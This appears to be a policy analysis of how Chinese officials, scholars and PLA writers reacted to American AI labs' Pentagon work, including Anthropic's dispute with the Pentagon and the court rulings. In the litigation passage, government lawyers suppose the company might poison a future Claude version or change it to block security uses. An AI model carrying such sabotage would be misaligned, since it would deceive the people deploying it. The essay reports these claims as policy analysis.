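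Chinese progress may also help to settle whether exclusion from American models was Beijing's main problem. If it was, Beijing should have relaxed somewhat as Chinese models caught up. By September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open model was about as good as the first version of Mythos at building exploits. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington research group CSIS, mentions suggestions that China had its own Mythos a few years ago. Those suggestions are hard to reconcile with Chinese officials' complaints that they can't get the American one, unless the officials were hiding what China had.

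### Beijing answers Dario Amodei

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

The next day, a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Asked about the essay on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at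 meeting* (2026) says that people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

Amodei's lobbying drew the response while his company, Anthropic, was under a Pentagon ban. A lab can therefore antagonize Beijing while refusing the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic arguably antagonized Beijing more than the labs that accepted those terms. Critics who admire Anthropic's refusal seldom count its campaign against chip exports as part of the security dilemma.

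The exchange is weaker evidence about Beijing's fears. Guo was answering a question at a regular press conference, and a spokesperson could hardly have welcomed an essay that called China a grave danger. Lee's comment to the Associated Press is more informative. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei wanted both cooperation and restrictions, but Beijing seems to have heard mainly the call for restrictions.

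### Comparing the responses

The causes of Beijing's alarm can be compared by who responded, what China did and how much money or trade was involved.

| American action | Most senior known response | Countermeasures | Money or trade affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip controls** | Xi, in the 2025 truce | Domestic chip program, limits on H200 imports, rare-earth controls (partly) | $2.4 billion of licensed chips sold in one quarter; 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong |
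| **Pentagon list of Chinese companies** | Government decision | Export controls on two American firms | Not reported |
| **Threatened sanctions over distillation** | Commerce Ministry spokesperson | Draft sanctions, not used | None reported |
| **Mythos** | Unnamed officials | None reported | None reported |
| **Amodei's essay** | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | None reported | None reported |
| **Labs' Pentagon contracts** | Official comments | None reported | None traced to them |

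Chips rank first on every measure. One quarter's sales of licensed chips came to three times the combined maximum value of the four Pentagon awards of 2025, and Beijing was willing to hold up a much larger trade.

It is less clear that model capability worries Beijing much more than contracts do. Mythos reportedly caused a good deal of private anxiety, but officials drafted sanctions to answer American action against Chinese companies, not the model or its use by American spies.

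The measures also give more weight to things that countries trade. China can answer a chip ban with a ban on rare earths, but it has no obvious export to withhold in response to a planning tool at an American headquarters. If the PLA responded to the labs' contracts, it would do so with classified programs, faster schedules or less testing, none of which requires a public announcement. The comparison therefore shows what Beijing bargains over, which may not be what most worries its military.

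China's response on chips is also mostly industrial, and Huawei's customers are largely civilian. A larger chip industry matters to an arms race, though it isn't one in itself, because the PLA can use the chips and China has less to lose from American sanctions once it makes its own.

### Whether the causes can be separated

The critics' defenders can reply that contracts, chips and capability act together. Washington justifies chip controls partly by the danger of military AI. The November 2026 rule applies to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A model that finds flaws in software is most frightening when an agency that breaks into networks uses it. If so, Beijing's fear depends on both the model and the military using it, and can't be divided into a share for each.

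The reply is stronger for capability than for chips. Washington justifies chip controls by citing military use by the PLA, and the controls began when OpenAI still forbade military work. They would probably have continued even if the labs had never sold anything to the Pentagon. The labs' defense work still has a weaker link to the controls, because every report of AI helping American forces in Iran makes it easier to argue that China must not have the same chips.

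A more capable model could worry Beijing more than a new contract. Suppose Beijing rates the harm that a model could do to China at 10 and puts the chance that the American government would use it that way at 80 percent. The expected harm is 10 × 0.8, or 8. If a new contract raises the chance to 90 percent, the expected harm rises by 1, to 9. If a new model instead doubles the possible harm, the expected harm rises by 8, to 16. Because the harm and the chance are multiplied, the 16 can't be divided between them, but the two increases can still be compared.

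Whether a contract or a more capable model worries Beijing more depends on how likely it already thought government use was. If it had put the chance at only 20 percent and the harm from such use at 10, the expected harm would be 2. A contract that raised the chance to 90 percent would raise the expected harm to 9, while doubling the model's power without a contract would raise it only to 4. The limited evidence suggests that Beijing's estimate was already high. PLA researchers had treated DeepMind's Go program as a sign of American state power, and the National Security Agency kept using Mythos after the Pentagon had banned its maker. A Chinese official who saw that would have little reason to think that the lack of a contract keeps the US government from using a model.

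If capability frightens Beijing, the labs still bear some responsibility, because they add to that fear whenever they build a stronger model, whoever buys it. A lab that turned down the Pentagon but trained a model better than Mythos would probably alarm China more than one that sold an old chatbot to the Army.

### Whether China is running the same race

Researchers at Brookings doubt that the two countries are competing for the same thing. American labs want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task a person can. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are more interested in using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In line with this difference, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

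In the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), Chan described Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer. American export controls have helped push China into a different contest, because Chinese companies can't get enough chips and so work hard on efficient models. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed on the podcast that "race" oversimplifies matters, but he thought that the idea was more deeply rooted in China and that American politicians use it more to justify what they already want to do.

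If China cares more about using AI widely than about having the most powerful model, a new American benchmark record should worry it less than the labs' rivalry with each other would suggest. Mythos is an exception because it could do damage right away. But on the Brookings view, the labs' defense work also matters more than it would seem from the chip figures, because the Pentagon contracts give more than a million staff access to models and send engineers to help them use them. Chinese planners who believe power comes from using AI widely would have good reason to study GenAI.mil, even if their government never retaliates against it.

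## What Chinese officials and experts have said about the labs' Pentagon work

The first known official Chinese statements about AI companies' work for the Pentagon came in March 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Chinese business media had covered the labs' turn to defense since at least December 2024, and some PLA researchers were using OpenAI's models. This gives some support to the second step in the critics' argument, that Beijing pays attention to the labs' contracts in particular. But neither of the two officials who spoke in March 2026 mentioned a contract. One complained that Washington makes technology companies serve its aims, and the other about how American forces use AI.

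### From January 2024 to the awards of 2025

The Intercept reported OpenAI's new usage policy two days after the change. No official Chinese reaction is known. That absence is weak evidence that Beijing missed the change, because remarks at a Chinese ministry briefing can easily go unreported abroad, and an intelligence officer who noticed it would have had no reason to say so publicly.

Chinese academics were already writing about the wider trend. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, studied the American military's turn to AI, including its efforts to bring military and civilian industry closer together. They predicted that this turn would spur other states to make similar changes and would sharpen competition between the great powers. They also expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence and advised China to watch American strategy closely and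 prepare. They describe the same action-reaction dynamic as the critics, but they are writing about the Pentagon's strategy as a whole, and their abstract names no company.

By the end of 2024 the labs' own part was much easier to see. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced defense deals within weeks of one another. On December 1 Fortune's Chinese site published *从Meta到OpenAI,人工智能公司正展开新“地盘争夺战”*, a translation of an American report on the labs' move into defense (Hays, 2024). Chinese readers could learn from it that agencies from the Air Force to the intelligence services were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral.

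On January 21, 2025, PLA Daily published an article titled, in an online translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. AGI is the American labs' stated goal, so at least some PLA theorists were taking that goal seriously five months before the Pentagon gave OpenAI its first award.

The Chinese business press covered that June 2025 award. TMTPOST's *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot to Defense* described it as a sign that AI had become "a core element of national security". No official Chinese comment on the award has come to light. In July, CDAO announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on a public website, where Chinese analysts could read about them.

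Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA had "very likely" built intelligence tools with American models. If so, some people in the PLA also knew of the labs from using their models, but they may not have cared about the labs' work for the Pentagon.

### Mao Ning on the power grids

On March 2, 2026, a reporter from Shenzhen TV, a state broadcaster, asked the Foreign Ministry about a news report that the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies. According to the question, the companies would help automate reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. AI tools would look for flaws that American forces could exploit in a conflict. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

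The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Mao said that American hackers had attacked China's critical infrastructure, and prepared footholds in it, "even before the development of AI", and that Washington "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its geopolitical, political and military goals. Mao added that China had expressed deep concern "through multiple channels" and would protect its networks "with all measures necessary".

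The word "targets" is probably a poor translation. MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026), which reproduces excerpts in Chinese, uses "objectives" instead. On that reading, Mao was accusing the companies of serving American aims in general, not of helping to select military targets.

Of the known official statements, Mao's comes closest to supporting the critics' argument, because it connects AI companies with a threat to China. But Mao named no company, and the complaint about American hacking predated the labs' involvement. By Mao's account, the labs had made an existing danger worse. Nobody outside the two governments can check the claim about "multiple channels", but if true, it would be stronger evidence of concern than any public statement, because a government seldom uses private meetings with a rival to raise matters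 it does not care about.

It probably matters that this plan targeted China. No Chinese official is known to have objected to OpenAI's 2025 award, which the company presented as mostly office work. Summarizing documents and mapping Chinese power grids are both defense work, but Beijing has far more reason to protest the second. If that explains the different reactions, a lab worried about provoking China should pay more attention to what its models will be used for than to whether the Pentagon is the customer.

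The anonymous American and Mao both described their own side as responding to the other. They may have been sincere, but both also had an obvious reason to say so.

### Jiang Bin and "The Terminator"

On March 11 a reporter asked Chinese defense ministry spokesperson Senior Colonel Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The reporter also mentioned the heavy use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. According to the ministry's transcript, Jiang warned against "the unrestricted application of AI by the military", using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Jiang said such choices would weaken ethical restraints in war and might let the technology run out of control, and that the world of *The Terminator*, a film in which machines fight humans, "could one day come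 true".

Only the question mentioned companies. Jiang talked about how American forces use AI, not who supplies it. A report in the state-run, Chinese-language Global Times, Wu (2026), *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*, left out the demand on the companies and instead cited Hegseth's wish for an "AI-first" fighting force. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn linked the labs more closely to Jiang's warning. Its report, *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026), presented the warning alongside the Pentagon's approval of Grok for classified use and its ban on Anthropic, neither of which Jiang had mentioned.

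Much of the statement was routine. On November 30, 2023, six weeks before OpenAI changed its policy, Jiang's colleague Wu Qian had told reporters that AI should be "people-centered" and used for good. According to the transcript of that press conference, Wu also opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Jiang repeated both points in nearly the same words. The phrase about "absolute military dominance," the film, and the warnings about life and death were new, and they fit the operations in Venezuela and Iran better than they fit any contract.

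The English version of Jiang's answer includes one clause missing from the Chinese text, that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Wu had said much the same in Chinese in 2023, so the clause may be a familiar phrase added by a translator rather than a promise meant only for foreigners.

### What the scholars said

Two Chinese scholars discussed the labs more directly that month in China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper. Yang (2026) interviewed them for *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, after the Pentagon banned Anthropic for refusing its terms. Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, warned that the Pentagon's push to build AI more deeply into military work could fuel a global arms race. Jiang thought that language models such as Claude were too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that their mistakes on a battlefield could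 make a conflict spread.

Jiang, a Chinese expert, reached the same conclusion as the critics, but as a forecast, and did not say that China was already speeding up. Jiang blamed the Pentagon's demands rather than the companies' willingness to sell.

Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, was more concerned with the companies' incentives. In remarks quoted by China Daily, Sun argued that when a government punishes firms for keeping safeguards, it teaches the whole industry to "prioritize contracts over constraints", and the danger then moves to the battlefield and to society. This could happen even if China never reacted, because American labs would be lowering their safeguards to compete with one another. Sun also saw the public support for Anthropic as a rejection of "unlimited militarization", not of all defense work.

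Both scholars treated the companies as separate from the American state, with their own principles that the state might override. Yang's article called Anthropic's refusal "principled". The PLA researchers who read AlphaGo as a sign of American state power saw less separation. The difference may come from the writers' professions or from the occasion, since a Chinese state newspaper has reason to praise a company that defies the Pentagon.

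Other Chinese commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes a great deal of irony on social media about Anthropic being in trouble with its own government after it had cut off Chinese-controlled firms and lobbied for tighter chip controls. A columnist on the Chinese news site Guancha was more sympathetic, and thought that Amodei feared powerful AI in anyone's hands and that Anthropic therefore "draws red lines in both directions".

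Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of official, semi-official and social media, cites several commentators who argue that a company may choose whether to join a defense program but cannot dictate how an army uses the technology. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a tool for making companies serve the government. American officials have long said much the same about Chinese companies. The survey points out that Beijing has an interest in making American AI policy look chaotic.

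If Chinese analysts were reassured by the limits that labs set on military use, the ban gave them a reason not to be. They saw the Pentagon punish a company for insisting on such limits and a competitor sign within hours. They probably learned more about American intentions from this than from the contracts themselves.

### Zhang Aoran on the classified networks

There is no known official Chinese comment on the classified-network agreements of May 2026, but Zhang Aoran analyzed them in a June 2026 study for Fudan University. Zhang argued that signing with eight companies weakens each of them, because the Pentagon can replace a supplier that objects to a use. Zhang concluded that the limits that matter are those in government contracts and procedures. As an example, Zhang cited a Reuters report that Google's classified agreement discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons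 without proper human control, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

Zhang also observed that other countries have few ways to check what a private company's model does inside a classified network. Critics make the same point about uncertainty, and here a Chinese researcher applied it to these particular agreements. No other known Chinese commentary discusses the labs' contracts in such detail.

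Yet Zhang wanted the Pentagon to keep records of model versions, data sources and human reviews, and even worried that overly rigid rules would make American forces less adaptable. Zhang wrote that China and the United States were both chasing faster decisions and both risked losing human control. Zhang did not use these facts to argue for a bigger budget.

Only two of the study's 45 references are to Chinese sources, and most of the rest are to Western news reports, American government documents and American research groups. The Pentagon publicizes its deals with the labs so that Congress and investors know about them, and Chinese researchers read the same announcements. If the Pentagon had publicized less, those researchers would have had less to notice, but they might also have imagined something worse.

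### PLA writers and the war with Iran

On April 23, 2026, a commentary in PLA Daily urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. According to Liu Zhen, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary described the campaign against Iran as the first in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing results. It said the war had "practically demonstrated and validated" the technology's potential and that a rapid transformation was "inevitable".

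PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, gave an American war, rather than a Pentagon purchase, as a reason to hurry. Maven still included Claude when the fighting began, so a lab's model may have contributed to the demonstration that impressed the newspaper, though nobody has publicly established how much.

Tye Graham, a former US Army officer who studies the PLA, surveyed this literature in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology named Maven and linked it to choosing targets, planning routes and autonomous attacks. Xu Fangming, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, thought the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled networks of sensors and weapons.

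Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, was less impressed by the software. Kuang credited the years of spying, technical collection and rehearsal that had supplied the AI's data, and warned that even powerful algorithms are of little use with outdated information. An officer who agreed would probably spend more on intelligence about Taiwan before spending more on models.

Graham's survey cites no PLA author who gives a lab's contract as a reason to move faster. It also suggests that the war mostly confirmed what these writers already thought, since much of their work on AI-assisted targeting predated it. Graham cautions that the articles do not prove any change in doctrine, forces or procurement. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They describe AI as essential to the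 PLA's goal of matching or exceeding the American military by the middle of the century. Because the PLA measures itself against American forces, the labs matter to it insofar as they strengthen those forces.

### How much each kind of source can prove

Chinese spokespeople would probably criticize American military AI even if no one in Beijing were alarmed, so their criticism is weak evidence that the labs' work worries Chinese leaders. A PLA purchasing document that gave a lab's Pentagon work as the reason for a short deadline would be much stronger evidence, but no such document is known. Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose the ministries would issue a critical statement 95 percent of the time if leaders were really worried and 80 percent of the time if they were not. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of real worry should then move only to 54 percent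 after seeing the statement. If the chance of finding the purchasing document were 20 percent with real worry and 2 percent without it, finding it should move the same person from 50 to 91 percent.

Official silence is also weak evidence that Chinese officials are unconcerned. If worried officials would make a discoverable public comment 30 percent of the time, and indifferent officials 10 percent of the time, then finding no comment would lower the estimated probability that they are worried only from 50 to 44 percent.

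Chinese scholars who write or speak in English have foreign readers in mind, and they have a reason to warn Americans that the Pentagon is causing an arms race. But Fudan also published Jiang Tianjiao's warning in Chinese, in a summary titled *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang, 2026). Fudan's readers are not the PLA's planners, however, and nothing shows how much influence Jiang has on those planners.

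PLA Daily is closer to the planners. Most of its readers are serving soldiers, but it has been on public sale since 1987, and its editors must know that foreign analysts read it. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026. Between 2018 and 2025, the number mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, and the number insisting that a human commander must have the final say rose from 45 to 153.

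Purchasing records, by contrast, suggest that the PLA hopes machines will make up for weak officers. Lim explains the difference by saying that PLA Daily prints what the institution is willing to authorize, while the records show what it buys. The gap has become more awkward since Xi's purges, which by January 2026 had removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim applies the same reasoning to what the newspaper leaves out. It discusses bad data and AI, but never suggests that frightened officers might feed false reports to the machines. The writers may have missed the problem, or the censors may not allow them to mention it.

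Lim's collection could also provide a better test of whether the PLA notices the labs. Lim's essay does not count the articles that name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google each year. Comparing that count with the number of all articles about American military AI would show whether attention jumped after the 2025 awards, though ChatGPT's popularity would also increase mentions of the companies.

Purchasing requests are harder to fake because a unit that misdescribes what it wants is likely to get the wrong thing. Award notices are less dependable because a dishonest bid can make a supplier look more capable than it is. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes a 266-person company in China's coal belt that the PLA banned from bidding for a year over falsified documents, and calls such violations common. Even when a bid is dishonest, the request still shows what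 the PLA wanted. Internal journals fall between requests and newspapers in reliability. Officers write them for colleagues who know the subject, which discourages empty boasting, but those officers still want promotions and funding. Purchasing requests, however, seldom include a reason for their timing.

### What Beijing might do about it

Even with these discounts, Beijing has very likely noticed. Mao Ning discussed American technology companies at the Foreign Ministry's podium, and a researcher at a leading Chinese university analyzed the classified agreements within six weeks. Someone who gave each of the critics' four steps an 80 percent chance might now raise the second, that China notices, to 95. That raises the chance of the whole argument only from 41 to 49 percent, because evidence that China noticed a contract does not show that it acted in response.

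The responses that Chinese sources have mentioned would also have very different effects. Mao promised to take "all measures necessary" to protect China's networks. Finding and repairing flaws in power grids would make China safer without threatening anyone, but the phrase could also cover counterattacks. PLA Daily's call for faster adoption of AI fits an arms race better, but the PLA was already trying to adopt AI quickly by 2023.

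China might also respond by targeting the companies' data centers. In April 2026 Zhao Lei and Liu Ning, of China's National Defense University, listed data centers among the facilities whose loss can weaken an enemy's forces, Breaking Defense reports. A month later, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security argued that commercial cloud and data centers become physical targets as AI does more of the work of intelligence and precision strikes. Each new military job for a commercial model gives an enemy planner another reason to target the data center that runs it, and that would raise the stakes of a war even if neither country bought more weapons. A refusal by the labs would not make every data center safe, though, because military use of cloud computing began before their contracts.

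## Whether the United States now has its own civil-military fusion

Beijing can learn little about a frontier lab from its decision to accept or refuse military work unless the lab was free to choose. American analysts face the same problem with Chinese companies and often assume that any of them will help the PLA if the Communist Party asks. If Washington can now make American labs help the US military, Chinese planners have good reason to treat OpenAI or Google as part of the American state, whatever the companies promise. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether it can, because the company refused, the government punished it, and two courts have since examined why.

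### The two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic wrote looser rules for military users than for the public, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had to rely on its contract to enforce both bans, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

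In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Senior officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had begun with 25 pages of restrictions, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. By February only the two bans were left. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. Companies don't answer to voters, so Hegseth had a point, but the military can predict what a missile will do far better than what a language model will do, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons came from Anthropic's own testing.

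On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

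### The order of February 27 and the lawsuits

That afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the handover. About an hour later Hegseth barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from hosting Claude for any customer. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

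Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, which they never signed, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or change a model the military has installed, the government's lawyers argued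 that the company might poison a future version. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can choose any supplier but cannot ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

The second case, before the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, concerned a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. On April 8 the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing. MeriTalk explained that the early rulings together excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but left it free to work for other agencies.

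On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent some national security uses, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). So a supplier that openly limits its product can fall under the same law as a saboteur. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

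### Contradictory instructions to contractors

In mid-July, while the judges were deliberating, the Air Force told many of the largest defense contractors that their software for weapons and control systems had to be free of Anthropic products by September 1, or they would risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said that they did not have to remove anything for now, though the outcome of the litigation could change this. A Pentagon official called the ban absolute and said that the pause was temporary.

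The military did continue replacing Claude in its own systems. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete. Yet the Pentagon's National Security Agency was still experimenting with Mythos, and in April Amodei had talked with senior White House officials about working together on that model. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would want such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

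Both rulings still stand. The designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of Pentagon work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government business and its dealings with contractors outside their military work. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials of both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive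 in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What the other labs signed

OpenAI says its own agreement has similar limits, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on them. Amodei's explanation, in a memo to staff that later leaked, was that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's politics. But he was writing about a rival on the day OpenAI took the contract, and the full text of its agreement isn't public.

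Google's terms suggest another explanation. The Pentagon seems to have accepted written limits as long as no company enforced them. Google's terms discourage the same two uses but give the company no veto, and according to a press report cited by Fudan University, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon therefore decides whether a particular use falls within the limits. Michael claimed in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

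A limit to "lawful" uses also constrains the Pentagon less than it may appear to. American rules on autonomous weapons come largely from a Pentagon directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, and Michael told senators in May that its autonomous weapons policy "absolutely needs updating". A lab that agrees to any lawful use therefore also accepts future changes to the rules. It has more protection on domestic surveillance, where the Constitution and acts of Congress limit the Pentagon, though Amodei complained that those laws are out of date.

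### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Who directs the work** | The Pentagon sets contract terms, and companies decide what to build | The Party sets national priorities, and companies compete for many military contracts |
| **Whether a firm may refuse** | Usually, but the president can compel some defense work | It can decline to bid, but the law requires help with intelligence work |
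| **What refusal costs** | Normally the contract; Anthropic also got a security designation | Seldom visible from outside |
| **Who owns the technology** | Mostly private investors | Mostly private investors at the leading AI companies, with some state funds |
| **What courts and the press can do** | Judges can block the government, and reporters can publish its records | The Party controls the courts and the main media |

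Chinese companies have broad legal duties to the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and anyone who obstructs it can be detained for up to 15 days, or longer if the obstruction is a crime. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and services once it declares a mobilization. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party branch in any company with at least three Party members, so the Party usually has people inside a large firm.

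The PLA can often buy or download what it wants without using these powers, and some companies would rather not work with it. In January 2024 Baidu's shares fell sharply after a newspaper linked its chatbot to research at a PLA university, and the company quickly denied any partnership with the university. Chinese firms have good commercial reasons to avoid military work, because it could lose them foreign customers and bring American sanctions.

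No leading Chinese AI company is publicly known to have rejected a military demand and then sued the government over it. Companies may refuse in private, where an official can drop a request without losing face. Outsiders can't tell whether a company refused, agreed or was never asked, so a Chinese firm's independence is hard to believe in even when it is real.

American companies can't always refuse their government either. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders, though no court has decided whether it could force a lab to remove limits from a model. American surveillance law lets the government compel communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, and Yahoo lost a secret court challenge to such an order in 2008. These laws are counterparts to China's intelligence law, but they cover fewer companies and activities,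 and American companies can contest them in court, where judges sometimes rule against the government.

The United States and China differ less than they used to in state ownership of companies. A Chinese state fund holds 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth company that Beijing later put under export controls. Washington has no comparable stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but as a customer and regulator it could still put severe pressure on Anthropic.

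### Fusion in all but name

The case for calling the American system civil-military fusion begins with how the government punished Anthropic. Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every business that sells to the military, when the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, as Lin agreed it was entitled to do. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would eliminate at least half of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the order. A government that can threaten a company with such losses can make other labs cooperate without an intelligence law like China's.

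The government has also moved closer to the companies in ways unrelated to Anthropic's refusal. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, OpenAI's then product chief Kevin Weil, and its former head of research Bob McGrew. They volunteered and serve part-time as advisers, so the Army does not control their companies. A Chinese analyst trying to judge how separate OpenAI is from the American military would still find it odd that one of its executives held an officer's commission.

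In June 2026 the administration banned foreigners, including some of the engineers who had built Mythos, from using Anthropic's strongest models. It lifted the ban after two weeks without a public explanation. By August it was telling the leading labs that it would review their new models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, complained that the first American export controls on AI models had hit an American company while Washington was loosening its chip controls on China. A Chinese official might conclude that the White House decides who may use a private lab's best models.

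### A firm that refused and kept trading

The same events also show how much an American company can still do to resist the government. Anthropic published its refusal and sued the government. Judge Lin ordered officials to stop enforcing much of the ban, and the order made private emails between Amodei and Michael public. The docket of the appeal lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, but only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon. Foreign companies can use these courts too. Lin mentions a 2026 case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of car sensors, in which the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in a government designation but left it in force.

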